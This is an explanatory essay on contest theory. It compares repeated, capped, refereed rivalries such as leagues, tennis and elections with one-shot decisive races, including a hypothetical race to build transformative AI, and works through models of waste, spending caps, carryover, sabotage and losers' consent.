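# Repeated bounded contests and one-shot decisive races: which kinds of rivalry stay safe

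## What makes a contest bounded, and what makes a race decisive

Rivals in a contest spend something they cannot get back, such as money, training or lives, to improve their chance of a prize that not all of them can have. Elections, lawsuits, patent races, wars and football matches are all contests of this kind, but they do very different amounts of damage. One plausible explanation is that some rivalries recur, so a loser can wait for the next round, while others are settled once and for all. But recurring rivalries usually also have limits on what anyone can lose, a referee, and an agreed way of telling who won, and any of these might explain the difference instead.

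In a typical European football league, about twenty clubs play one another home and away from late summer to spring. One club finishes top and a few drop to the division below, but every club starts the next season on zero points, and relegated clubs can climb back up. The champions do keep some advantages, such as prize money, a place in European competition and an easier time signing players.

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Suppose the first company or state to build it could then improve its own systems faster than anyone else could follow, or could disarm its rivals. The runner-up would have no later chance to compete. Whether a lead in AI would last like that is an open question, but if it did, the race would be fully decisive.

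A bounded contest is a competition whose rules limit what contestants can stake, win or lose, and allow the loser to compete again. The league season is close to one. In a decisive race, such as the imagined AI race, the winner gains a lead that rivals can never close. Most real rivalries fall between the two.

### Stake, carryover and the shadow of the future

The stake is the difference between what a contestant has after winning and what it has after losing. It can be much larger than the prize, because winning one round may also give an advantage in the next, called carryover. The shadow of the future is the weight that contestants give to later rounds, which economists write as a discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.9 means that a prize in the next round counts for nine-tenths of the same prize now, either because contestants are impatient or because there is a one-in-ten chance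 that the next round won't happen.

These quantities fit together in one line, and the model of repeated contests by Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025), in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, rests on the same accounting:

stake = prize + discount factor × (value of entering the next round as the winner − value of entering it as the loser)

Suppose the prize is 100 in every round and the discount factor is 0.9. With no carryover, both sides enter the next round level, so the bracket is zero and the stake is 100. If the winner of the first round instead takes every later prize unopposed, its future is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 and the loser's is worth nothing, so the stake is 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000. The stake is ten times as large, although the prize in each round is the same. If the contestants are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, the stake is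 10,000. Patience therefore raises the stake of a decisive race, although people usually expect it to encourage restraint.

The case for restraint comes from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect. If the game is repeated against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, steady cooperation scores 3 / (1 − w), where w is the discount factor, while defection scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation does at least as well when w is one half or more.

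Axelrod makes two assumptions that a decisive race breaks. The first is that players do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they would have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The second is that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. Winning a decisive race is a way of eliminating the other player, and everyone knows that the winning round is the last, so his result does not automatically apply to such races.

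### Four features that might make rivalry safe

In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga (1949) argued that play, in which he included contests, is set apart from the rest of life. It goes on within fixed limits of time and place, on a tennis court, at a card table or even in a court of justice, and under rules that bind absolutely while it lasts. He also distinguished the cheat, who pretends to keep the rules and so still acknowledges them, from the spoil-sport, who walks out and breaks the game for everyone. That difference, he observed, is why people forgive cheats more readily.

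Huizinga also held that nobody can profit from play, which limits how widely his account applies. In *The Structure and Classification of Games*, the French sociologist Roger Caillois objected that it leaves out games of chance played for money. He found Huizinga's formula "rules freely accepted but absolutely binding" less problematic, and it is the useful part of the account for contests over office, territory or markets.

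Repeated contests give the loser another chance to win. A party that expects another election in four years gives up less by conceding than a party that expects none. The winner may lose next time, so it has a reason not to rig the rules. Bystanders know when the rivalry will be most intense and can plan around those dates. But repetition can also hurt them, because rivals who meet often can learn to collude. Axelrod notes that collusion between businesses is a form of cooperation that benefits the firms and harms everyone else.

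A cap on stakes can limit what contestants put in, as a spending limit or a ban on a weapon does, or what the winner gains, as a fixed term of office or an expiring patent does. Caps leave the loser able to compete again. They give contestants less reason to cheat or gamble for victory, but also a smaller reward for being better. A cap on inputs also benefits bystanders by limiting the resources the rivalry uses up. A contest can have one kind of cap without the other. For example, a country may limit campaign spending strictly and still let the election decide who commands the army.

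An adjudicator is a person or body that contestants accept as the judge of who won and who broke the rules. A court that the losing side ignores does not qualify. With an adjudicator in place, the loser can lodge a complaint instead of fighting, the winner holds a title that others honour, and bystanders need not choose sides. Men's professional tennis divides the job among many officials. The contents pages of ATP's *2026 Rulebook* (2025) list a supervisor, a chair umpire, a review official, line umpires, a referee and a chief of umpires, and the index to the ATP rules has an entry headed "Players Don't Call Lines". These officials can punish a cheat, but to deal with a spoil-sport they need help from outside the match, such as a tour that players cannot afford to leave.

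When a contest has a clear winner, everybody knows when to stop. The loser stops spending on a lost cause, the winner stops defending, and outsiders know whom to deal with. Unlike the other features, however, a clear winner doesn't distinguish a bounded contest from a decisive race, which would have the clearest winner of all. A clear result can end a fight quickly without improving the loser's prospects.

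The six cases below combine the features differently. The last column gives carryover, which is not one of the four candidates but affects how much each of them matters.

| Rivalry | Recurring rounds | Capped stakes | Recognized adjudicator | Clear winner | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis tour | Yes, most weeks of the year | Yes | Yes | Yes, in every match | Modest: ranking points expire |
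| National election | Yes, at set or limited intervals | Partly: the term of office ends | Yes, where courts and election bodies are independent | Usually | Differs by country |
| Patent race | One race per invention | Partly: the patent expires | Yes: patent office and courts | Yes, though rivals often sue | Can be large: know-how and follow-on patents |
| Agreed pitched battle | None planned | By custom at most | None | Usually: the side that holds the field | Large: the loser's dead do not return |
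| Best-of-seven series | Up to seven games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large: each win counts to the end |
| AI race | Frequent model releases, perhaps none that matter after transformative AI | No limit common to all contestants | None that all contestants accept | Unclear now, total if a lead proved permanent | Unsettled |

Each row has a different combination of features. Inventors racing for a patent have a referee but no rematch over the same invention. Two armies that agree on a field may get a clear result without a referee. AI developers currently compete through repeated releases, with no common cap or referee. Because the features vary independently, comparing cases could in principle separate their effects. Comparing only organised sports would not, because they tend to have all four features.

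### Rounds without a fresh start

A best-of-seven series has many rounds but still ends with one winner and one loser, and its early games affect the later ones. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses contests made up of many battles, such as best-of series and tugs-of-war, where the winner of a tug-of-war is the first player to get a set number of wins ahead. It singles out a property called exchangeability, which means that only the number of past wins matters, not their order. An early win in such a contest keeps its full value, which gives the contest a "long memory". The player who trails sees little chance of winning and eases off, and the leader then wins with little effort.

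Suppose two equally able players compete in a best-of-three series, and each one's chance of winning a game equals their share of the total effort in that game, which is the simplest form of contest success function. The equations of Deng and colleagues then imply that the winner of the first game puts three times as much effort into the second as the loser does, wins it with probability three-quarters, and takes the series with probability seven-eighths. If each game were a coin toss, the winner of the first would take the series with probability three-quarters, so the extra eighth comes entirely from discouragement. Real players may not calculate like this, and Deng and colleagues cite an exception, Gelder's 2014 result that a player who has fallen behind may drastically outperform the leader when losing brings a severe penalty. The runner-up in a decisive race faces such a penalty.

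An advantage can also carry over from one complete contest to the next. Deck and colleagues had 80 participants at the University of Alabama compete in pairs, repeatedly buying raffle tickets for a prize of 1,000 units, with a random end. In one version, the winner of each raffle kept three-fifths of the tickets they had bought for the next one. The number of rounds was the same in both versions. Excluding the opening raffles, in which nobody yet held an advantage, pairs in the early part of the experiment spent about 694 units per raffle without carryover and about 957 with it. Theory had predicted 500 and 452, so the players overspent in both versions, and carryover raised spending instead of slightly lowering it. The participants were mostly business students playing for small sums, but the comparison separates the effect of carryover from that of repetition, which is seldom possible in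 real rivalries.

Elections are an obvious worry because winning one can make it easier to win the next. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) examined all presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945 and found that national winners have an advantage at the next vote, though on average a short-lived one. It found that winners in established democracies go on to perform better at the polls, while in less democratic countries the advantage comes mainly from manipulating the fairness and timing of elections. A government that can do that has used its victory to gain control over later elections, so they no longer protect anyone.

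Sports organisers adjust how much past results count in later contests. In the 2026 men's tennis rankings, according to Open Era Rankings, a player counts his best 18 results plus the season-ending finals, and a result generally drops out after 52 weeks, so last year's champion has to win again to replace the points he loses from that tournament. Both keeping and discarding past results have drawbacks. In the simulations of 24-team tournaments in *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017), the outcome was slightly more predetermined when teams took all their preliminary points into the main round. Organisers sometimes still want carryover. *Gaining advantage by winning contests* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2020) models a pair of contests in which the winner of the first becomes more productive in the second, and finds that a well-chosen advantage can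 raise total effort by up to a quarter over a single even contest.

### What "safe" means

Sports promoters want rivals to put in more effort, while arms controllers fear it, so "safe" needs a fixed definition. One rivalry is safer than another if it brings less violence, recklessness and waste, and if its result lasts.

Violence means that people are killed, injured or driven out. Recklessness is taking risks that a contestant would refuse if no rival were close, whether the risk falls on the contestant (a driver who brakes too late) or on others (a firm that skips its tests). Waste is effort that cancels out between rivals. Economists call it rent dissipation and measure it as total effort divided by the value of the prize, so a ratio of one means that the contestants' combined effort was worth as much as the prize. A result holds when the losers accept it and keep to the rules, which political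 scientists call losers' consent.

The four do not always go together. A conqueror who kills the opposition gets a lasting result. A long lawsuit may hurt nobody but use up the whole inheritance. The sharpest conflict is between limiting waste and keeping the loser's hopes alive. Deng and colleagues compare exchangeable contests with one in which the prize goes to the first player to win a set number of battles in a row. A single defeat wipes out the leader's run, so the trailing player never despairs. Both keep fighting, and as the required run grows longer, their combined effort approaches the full value of the prize. In exchangeable contests, discouragement keeps effort well short of that. A format that always leaves the loser a way back can therefore waste more. Whether that matters depends on what the effort consists of, since hours of training and rounds of ammunition are counted the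 same way.

No single kind of evidence covers all four parts of the definition. In a formal model, a theorist can change one feature and hold the others fixed, which is impossible with historical cases, but the conclusions depend on assumptions about how people choose. Laboratory experiments test those assumptions on real people, for stakes of a few dollars. Sports records cover thousands of contests with known rules and exact results, so they are good for detecting recklessness, sabotage and collusion inside a contest that is already bounded. They cannot show what happens when the loser has no other options. The governance of leagues shows whether caps and referees survive when rich contestants want to remove them. Elections, battles and arms treaties involve power and lives, so they bear directly on violence and losers' consent, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. The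 AI competition has the highest claimed stakes and the shortest record. It can show how developers behave when they believe that a race may be decisive, but that belief is untested.

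## Contest models: prizes, caps and the number of rounds

A contest model has four parts: the rivals, what they can win, what they give up by making an effort, and a contest success function that turns effort into chances of winning. The simplest models have one round and no spending limit, and economists have added more rounds and caps.

### The gap between winning and losing

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a firm might pay its staff by rank instead of by output. In their model two equally able workers compete for two prizes that the firm announces in advance. A worker's output is the skill the worker has paid to acquire, plus luck. Whoever produces more takes the larger prize, and the margin doesn't matter. Each worker then invests in skill up to the point where

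marginal cost of effort = (first prize − second prize) × g

Here g is the amount by which one more unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning when the two workers are level. Suppose g is 3 percentage points and the marginal cost of effort equals the effort already made. Each worker then makes 3 units of effort when the gap between the prizes is 100, and 6 when it is 200. Adding 50 to both prizes makes people more willing to enter but does not change their effort. More luck lowers g, which reduces effort.

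The gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is the stake described in the first section. A consolation prize therefore calms a contest only if the winner's prize doesn't rise with it.

High effort can be desirable in this model because the firm sells what the workers produce. Lazear and Rosen show that competition between firms pushes the pay gap to the size at which an extra unit of effort costs as much as it is worth to buyers, the same result as paying by the piece. A firm that sets the gap too wide gets too much effort, and its workers leave for a firm with a narrower one. The argument also offers an explanation for why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skill has not changed. The prospect of the raise has been motivating everyone below.

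### One prize of 100, or ten prizes of 10

When two firms lobby for the same licence, their lobbying produces nothing that a customer would buy. In the standard model of such rivalry, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* applies the model to party advertising, legal fees and the cost of raising armies.

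Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100. If one spends x and the other y, the first expects a net gain of 100 × x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 100 × y/(x + y)², so it spends until that figure falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Since the rivals are equal, x = y, and each spends 25. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 25, and together they spend half the value of the prize. The total waste grows with the number of rivals. With n of them, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so five rivals spend 80 in total and ten spend 90.

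If the same 100 is split into ten prizes of 10 and every round starts level, each side spends 2.5 per round, or 25 over the ten rounds. Together they still spend 50, so repetition doesn't reduce the waste, but it makes the results much less spread out. One side's winnings average 50 in both formats, while their standard deviation falls from 50 to about 16. In the single contest, a contestant loses 25 half the time. Over ten rounds, it loses money only if it wins two rounds or fewer, which happens about 5% of the time.

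This depends on luck being independent from round to round. Lazear and Rosen make the same point about careers, where a worker can use savings to even out good and bad years, but not a lasting difference in ability that takes years to show. If one side is better, it has the advantage in every round, so adding rounds doesn't even out the results.

The claim about waste also depends on the success function. In Tullock's formula, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so dividing the prize by ten divides all spending by ten. Corchón describes an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference. Suppose each unit of extra spending adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning. When the prize is 10, a unit of spending returns at most 0.5, so neither side spends anything. When the prize is 100, the first unit returns 5, so both sides spend. Under this formula, splitting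 the prize of 100 into ten rounds of 10 would remove the waste completely. Corchón considers difference formulas problematic because switching from dollars to cents changes the odds. That is a fair objection to using one everywhere, but it doesn't show which formula fits a particular rivalry.

### When a spending cap works

In Tullock's contest between equal rivals, a spending cap is the simplest way to reduce waste. If neither may spend more than 15, both spend 15 and the total falls from 50 to 30.

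A cap on spending can go wrong when the rivals are unequal. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists who want the same favour from a politician. They compete in an all-pay auction, where whoever spends more wins for certain and both lose what they spent. For example, the favour might be worth 100 to one lobbyist and 40 to the other.

Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist will never pay more than 40, so the stronger one never needs to either. A rival could top any predictable bid, so both bid at random. The stronger bids anything from 0 to 40 and pays 20 on average. The weaker stays out 60% of the time and pays 8 on average. Total spending averages 28, and the stronger lobbyist wins 80% of the time.

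With a cap of 19, the weaker lobbyist can match the most that the stronger is allowed to spend. A tie gives it an even chance of a favour it values at 40, so spending 19 brings an expected return of 20. Both therefore spend the full 19, total spending rises to 38, and each wins the favour half the time. The stronger lobbyist's expected profit falls from 60 to 31, and the weaker one's rises from zero to 1.

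| Cap on each lobbyist | Expected total spending | Chance that the stronger lobbyist wins |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any cap between 20 and 40 | 28 | 80% |
| 19 | 38 | 50% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

A cap therefore cuts spending in this example only when it is below 14. Caps between 14 and 20 raise spending, but this range shrinks as the two valuations get closer and vanishes when they are equal. Without a cap, two lobbyists who both value the favour at 100 spend 100 in total. A cap of 50 or more does not change that total, and a lower cap reduces it. Very low caps can also attract new entrants. A cap of 9 would reduce the original pair's spending to 18, but a third lobbyist who values the favour at 30 would then find it worth joining, raising the total to 27.

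Capping the prize reduces spending more reliably than capping spending itself. If the favour were worth half as much to each lobbyist, uncapped spending would fall from 28 to 14, because spending in the model scales with the two valuations.

Several economists have tested how fragile the perverse result is. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein examined caps that a lobbyist can exceed by paying a penalty or by spending less efficiently. One version of their comment, also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, finds that such a cap reduces spending, but Che and Gale's 2006 reply, which has the same main title, reports their finding as no effect. Either way, a leaky cap doesn't raise spending. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the amount a government should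 expect in advance. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, let the politician prefer one lobbyist's policy. Tightening a binding cap then always reduces total spending, and the cap always helps the side the politician favours.

The perverse case arises only when rivals are unequal, the cap is rigid and falls in a fairly narrow range, and the politician doesn't care who wins. It still matters because organisers often introduce caps when rivals are unequal, as in sports leagues. Szymanski (2003), in *The Economic Design of Sporting Contests*, reviews the use of contest theory to analyse the leagues' salary caps. Che and Gale also suggest that limiting each firm's research spending could raise total research spending and bring an innovation sooner. A cap meant to slow a technological race could therefore speed it up.

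### When early wins count later

The ten rounds in the Tullock example all started level. In a patent race, a firm that has solved the first technical problem starts the next round closer to the patent than its rival. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled such races in the 1980s as series of battles. *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad's 2010 review of this literature, explains the central result, the discouragement effect, in terms of what each side gains from winning the next battle.

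As an example, the table lists the stakes in a best-of-three series for a prize of 100, with Tullock's formula deciding each game. These stakes come from solving the series backwards from the last game, and they produce the odds given in the first section.

| Position | Stake for each side | Spending in that game |
|---|---|---|
| One game each | 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 |
| One side leads 1–0 | 75 for the leader, 25 for the other | 14 and 5 |
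| Before the first game | 66 and 66 | 16 and 16 |

When the series is tied at one game each, it becomes a single contest for 100, from which each side expects a profit of 25. A player who trails 1–0 is therefore playing for a position worth only 25, while the leader is playing for 75, the difference between 100 and 25. The trailing player eases off because catching up would just lead to another game that takes a lot of effort, and the leader can then ease off too.

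Average spending over the whole series is 64, compared with 50 for a single contest, and half of the 64 goes on the first game. Dividing a prize into battles that build on one another therefore leads to more spending than dividing it into separate prizes, even though the later battles are often one-sided.

The effect is stronger when the higher spender always wins. Konrad analyses a tennis-style race to three sets under that rule. Two level players together spend, on average, as much as they could win, so being level is worth nothing to either of them. A player who falls behind would therefore gain nothing by drawing level, and stops trying. The first set decides the contest, and the players spend the value of the entire prize on it.

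Deng and colleagues describe a tug-of-war in which the score may reset to level after any battle, so no lead is secure, as in the consecutive-win format from the first section. Resets before the prize is awarded keep contestants using up a lot of resources, but starting over after each award, as in the ten-round example, only spreads the risk.

Some models predict that laggards keep competing. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014), in *Keep on Fighting*, study a series in which each win gives an advantage in later contests. They find that the laggard always outspends the leader at some stage, most likely when it is far behind or the series is nearly over. *Fighting for Lemons* models rivals who are unsure what the prize is worth. Losing a battle suggests that the other side rates the prize highly, which raises the loser's own estimate of its value. This can outweigh the discouragement of falling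 behind.

Carryover matters most when a loser drops out for good. Konrad describes a contest in which the winner of each round stays on as incumbent, the loser disappears, and a new challenger arrives for the next round. With a prize of 100 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, the stake is about 129, and each side spends about 32 per round instead of 25. In the first section, a winner who took every later prize unopposed had a stake of 1,000. The loser drops out in both cases, but Konrad's incumbent has to keep fighting, which removes most of the position's value. A race therefore becomes decisive in the dangerous sense when it eliminates all later challengers as well as today's loser.

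The loser's prospects also have some effect. Konrad compares an asset owner who meets a new bandit every period with one who meets the same bandit again and again until the bandit succeeds. A bandit who can come back fights less hard each time, because he will have another chance if he loses. Konrad cautions that the comparison is not simple, since the owner changes behaviour as well, but it is the most direct support in these models for the idea that rivals fight less hard when a rematch is possible.

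The prospect of total defeat can also keep a rivalry peaceful. Konrad credits this result to Preston McAfee, who analysed a tug-of-war in which the loss from defeat is larger than the gain from victory, for example −100 against +40. When one side is a single step from victory, the other will put far more effort into avoiding defeat than the leader will put into winning. The leader gains nothing by getting that close, so both may stay near the middle and make no effort, possibly for ever. This works only if the side in danger can see defeat coming and has time to respond, and in a race that one breakthrough could settle, it would have no such warning.

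### Gambling and sabotage

Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants can't choose how much luck affects their results. They expect that risk-averse workers who could choose would be too cautious. But a contestant who is behind has a reason to take more risk.

Suppose a contestant trails by 20 points with one round left, and the combined luck of both sides is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The trailing side wins 2.3% of the time. A gamble that lowers its average score by 5 points but doubles the standard deviation raises that chance to 10.6%. If it cares only about finishing first, it is better off taking the gamble, while the leader is better off with as little luck as possible.

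A larger stake makes the laggard willing to accept a greater risk of harm. The gamble raises its chance of winning by about 8 percentage points, which is worth about 8 at a stake of 100 and about 83 at a stake of 1,000. If the gamble also carries a risk of injury that the laggard counts as a loss of 20, it is worth taking only at the larger stake.

Level contestants can also be tempted to take risks. More luck lowers g in the equation above, so both sides make less effort and each still wins half the time. In Hans Hvide's 2002 tournament model, contestants choose both their risk and their effort, and the predicted result is high risk and low effort. The prize scheme then fails an organiser who wants good work, while the effect on bystanders depends on what happens when a gamble fails.

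The same equation gives contestants a reason to sabotage rivals. Because only the difference between two outputs matters, reducing a rival's output by one unit helps exactly as much as raising one's own by one unit. Edward Lazear developed this point in 1989 and argued that firms whose workers can harm one another should keep pay gaps small.

In the example where g is 3 percentage points, suppose that the first unit of sabotage costs 2, because the referee might notice it, and that the cost of each further unit rises at the same rate as the cost of honest effort. At a prize gap of 50, another unit of advantage is worth 1.5, so each worker makes 1.5 units of effort and does not sabotage the other. At a gap of 100, the advantage is worth 3, and each makes 3 units of effort and 1 unit of sabotage, which leaves 2 units of output apiece. At a gap of 200, effort is 6 and sabotage is 4, so output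 is still 2. Once the gap is large enough to induce sabotage, widening it further increases sabotage as much as effort, and output does not rise.

A stricter referee can fix this. If the penalty for the first unit of sabotage were more than 6, nobody would sabotage at a gap of 200, and all 6 units of effort would remain. But the penalty has to grow with the stake. At a gap of 2,000 it would have to exceed 60, and in a race for a permanent lead it might have to be larger than any referee could impose.

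The incentive to sabotage is strongest when there are only two rivals. In a large field, a contestant who sabotages one competitor bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with all the others.

### Costs that fall outside the contest

All these calculations count only what rivals spend and win. If every unit that Tullock's two contestants spend also does one unit of damage to bystanders, the total cost of the contest rises from 50 to 100, the full value of the prize. Neither contestant would change its spending, because neither bears the damage. If each unit spent by either contestant instead did one unit of damage to both of them, each would spend 12.5 instead of 25. Models of AI races build on a shared risk of this sort.

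Treating all contest spending as waste would be the opposite error. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value to society, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from those that produce something of value, such as a competition for a research grant. A planner would stop the first kind and might subsidise the second.

The effect of a cap on total value depends on how the money is used. In the lobbying example, if the politician can use every contribution, the cap of 19 reduces total value from 88 to 70, because the favour more often goes to the lobbyist who values it less. If the money buys only advertisements that cancel out, the cap reduces total value from 60 to 32. Che and Gale accept that a cap could still do good if the weaker lobbyist represents millions of consumers who each leave the work to others. Its valuation would then understate what the favour is worth to society,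 and the cap would help it win more often.

People also spend more than these equations predict, as the raffle players in Alabama did. The predicted amounts are therefore too low, but this matters less for comparing formats unless one format provokes more overspending than another.

Contest models also assume that the loser accepts the loss. A firm that runs a promotion tournament pays the prizes under a contract that courts can enforce. The loser of an election or a war may be able to fight on, so losing is worth at least what it expects to get from fighting on. The rules alone then do not determine the stake.

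## Models of when a loser accepts defeat

Political scientists and economists model the loser as comparing what it expects from accepting the result with what it expects from fighting on. Caring more about the future makes rivals more peaceful in some of these models and more likely to go to war in others.

### Tossing a coin for power

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Przeworski replaces the election with a coin toss, which need not be fair. The government stays in office on heads and leaves on tails. The winner takes a share x of the benefits of power, more than half but less than all, and the loser gets 1 − x. The constitution sets the limit on x. The two sides toss the coin again at the end of the term. The result does not depend on how anyone has governed, so voters cannot use it to reward or punish a government. If the two sides keep the peace, it is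 only because they expect to take turns.

The winner of today's toss expects x now plus V_W, the present value of everything it will get in later rounds. The loser expects 1 − x plus V_L, its own value of the later rounds. V_W and V_L depend on x and on e, the chance that the incumbent wins the next toss. If R_W and R_L are what the winner and the loser would expect from a violent conflict, both sides keep to the rules when

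x + V_W > R_W and (1 − x) + V_L > R_L

The winner has a condition too because it must be willing to toss the coin again when its term ends.

Suppose the benefits of power are worth 1 per round, the winner's share x is 0.7 and the discount factor is 0.9. A fight gives each side an even chance of taking all the benefits permanently. These are worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a fight is worth 5 minus its cost. If a fair coin decides who holds power in each round, the loser gets 0.3 now and an average of 0.5 in each later round, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. It accepts defeat if fighting would cost it more than 0.2.

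If the incumbent never loses, the loser gets 0.3 in every round, or 3 in total, and accepts defeat only if fighting costs more than 2. If one loss ends the game and leaves the loser with nothing, it accepts only if fighting costs more than 5. In all three cases, the loser accepts only if fighting costs more than half the stake. The stake is 0.4 with a fair coin, 4 with a permanent incumbent and 10 when one loss is final.

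These thresholds show how much the loser's chance of a comeback matters. In Przeworski's figures, democracies fall more often when one party dominates the legislature, which is consistent with the thresholds. But a loser may accept an unfair bargain. If a fight would reduce each side's payoff by 4, fighting is worth only 1, and the loser will accept 0.1 per round forever. Przeworski points out that this loss also restrains the incumbent, who would suffer it after provoking a rebellion.

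Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, add the condition that the more an election changes policy, the less certain the incumbent's victory must be for the parties to hold elections and respect the results. The same holds in the coin-toss example. Suppose a fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.5. When x is 0.7, the loser accepts defeat as long as the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss is below about 83%. When x is 0.9, the limit falls to about 61%, and if the winner takes everything for its term, the coin must be fair.

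Constitutional limits on what winners can change cap the stakes of an election. In the model of Przeworski and colleagues, such limits let competitive elections survive under a wider range of military balances, but only in divided societies.

### Why hold a vote instead of tossing a coin?

Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) sets out a version of Przeworski's model in which both sides accept election results only if each side's chance of winning an election is close to its chance of winning a fight. Suppose fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits of power, and one side would win a fight 70% of the time. That side rebels if its chance of winning elections is below 56%, and its rival rebels if that chance is above 76%. The less a fight destroys, the narrower the range in which neither side rebels.

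Fearon then objects that this argument does not require an election. Tossing an actual coin would work better, because the parties could weight it to match their military odds. Parties that dislike risk would do better still to let one of them govern permanently and divide the benefits in fixed shares, enforced by the threat of war.

Przeworski argues against fixed shares because no contract can foresee every decision a government will face, and whoever holds office settles what the contract leaves out. A permanent ruler could use that power to weaken the other side until it could no longer enforce its share. Alternating the office prevents this. Fearon replies that the argument explains only why power should alternate, and that an election is an absurdly elaborate way to produce a random result.

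His own explanation starts with the difficulty of organising a rebellion. In each period of his model, a ruler shares part of a fixed sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. Protesting is costly, and it removes the ruler only if enough citizens do it at once. Each citizen sees only his or her own payment, so a pensioner whose pension doesn't arrive cannot tell whether the ruler has cheated everyone or only a few. Small protests also go unseen. As a result, no one protests and the ruler keeps the whole sum.

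When elections have a fixed date, all citizens can see if the ruler cancels one or rigs it blatantly. Each knows that the others have noticed too, so they can coordinate a protest. The vote count also pools what citizens separately know about the ruler's record, which is especially useful when they cannot tell theft from bad luck. Without elections, citizens would sometimes have to rebel against an honest ruler to keep rulers honest, whereas with elections it is enough that they would rebel against a ruler who loses and refuses to leave.

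Przeworski instead calls voting "flexing muscles", because both sides can learn from the count roughly who would win a fight. He accepts that this works less well once professional armies rather than numbers decide wars. Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig, in *Ethnic Conflicts and the Informational Dividend of Democracy*, apply a similar idea to ethnic groups that are unsure how many people their rivals can mobilise. A fair election reveals this, so the groups can strike a bargain without fighting.

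A coin toss provides none of this information. If these accounts are right, a clear, public result helps keep the peace beyond what recurring rounds do. But the protection in Fearon's model is weaker against subtle fraud, because it depends on everyone recognising the violation.

### When victory removes the rival

In the coin-toss model, a loser that accepts the result can always return. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) examine what happens when fighting can bring permanent victory and peace is expensive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) developed the argument earlier for a conflict with a fixed number of periods.

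In one model, two rivals want the same prize in every round. No authority can enforce a promise to disarm, so both buy arms each round, whether they fight or not. They can agree to divide the prize, and one can pay the other to keep the peace. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in all later rounds and never needs arms again, while the loser gets nothing.

Let Y be the prize in each round, A the two sides' combined arms spending per round, and D the value that a fight destroys in the round when it happens. Let p be the probability that there is another round. The sides have already paid for this round's arms when they decide, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. Each later round counts for p, p², p³ and so on, which add up to p / (1 − p). Together, the two sides can therefore expect

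from a fight: Y − D + Y × p / (1 − p)

from peace: Y + (Y − A) × p / (1 − p)

Since one side can compensate the other, they settle whenever peace is worth more to the pair. Subtracting the two lines, peace is worth more when

D > A × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the damage from one fight, and the right side is the value of all future arms spending. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives D − pD > pA, or D > p × (A + D). The critical continuation probability is therefore

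p* = D / (A + D)

Above it the rivals fight, and below it they settle.

Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms, and a fight destroys 30. Fighting has the higher expected payoff when the probability of another round exceeds the critical value of 30 / (60 + 30), or one-third. If the game is certain to end after this round, each side expects 20 from peace and 5 from fighting. If each round has an even chance of being followed by another, each side expects 40 from peace and 55 from fighting. McBride and Skaperdas tested these numbers in the laboratory, and participants chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue.

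When rivals can choose how much to spend on arms, a longer future also raises the amount they spend to keep the peace. With Tullock's formula for the odds, each side again spends a quarter of what the winner would gain. In the example, this is 30 when the continuation probability is one-third and 42.5 when it is one-half. The rivals' combined spending per round therefore rises from 60 to 85, leaving only 15 of the prize to share.

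McBride and Skaperdas suggest that hopes of lasting dominance help explain why the First World War continued after trench warfare had made its destructiveness obvious. This is an interpretation of history rather than a test, but models of mistaken optimism struggle to explain why the war went on. After years of stalemate, neither side could have been badly misinformed about how destructive further fighting would be.

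### When one rival is getting stronger

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows that two states would always do better to draw lots for a disputed territory, with the same odds as a war, than to fight over it, because war destroys things both sides could have shared. This holds even if they cannot divide the territory. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the territory over. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but of little use if the loser can still go to court.

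A large, rapid shift in power can lead to war. A state that expects to be much weaker soon wants its rival to promise not to exploit the shift, but the rival cannot make that promise credibly.

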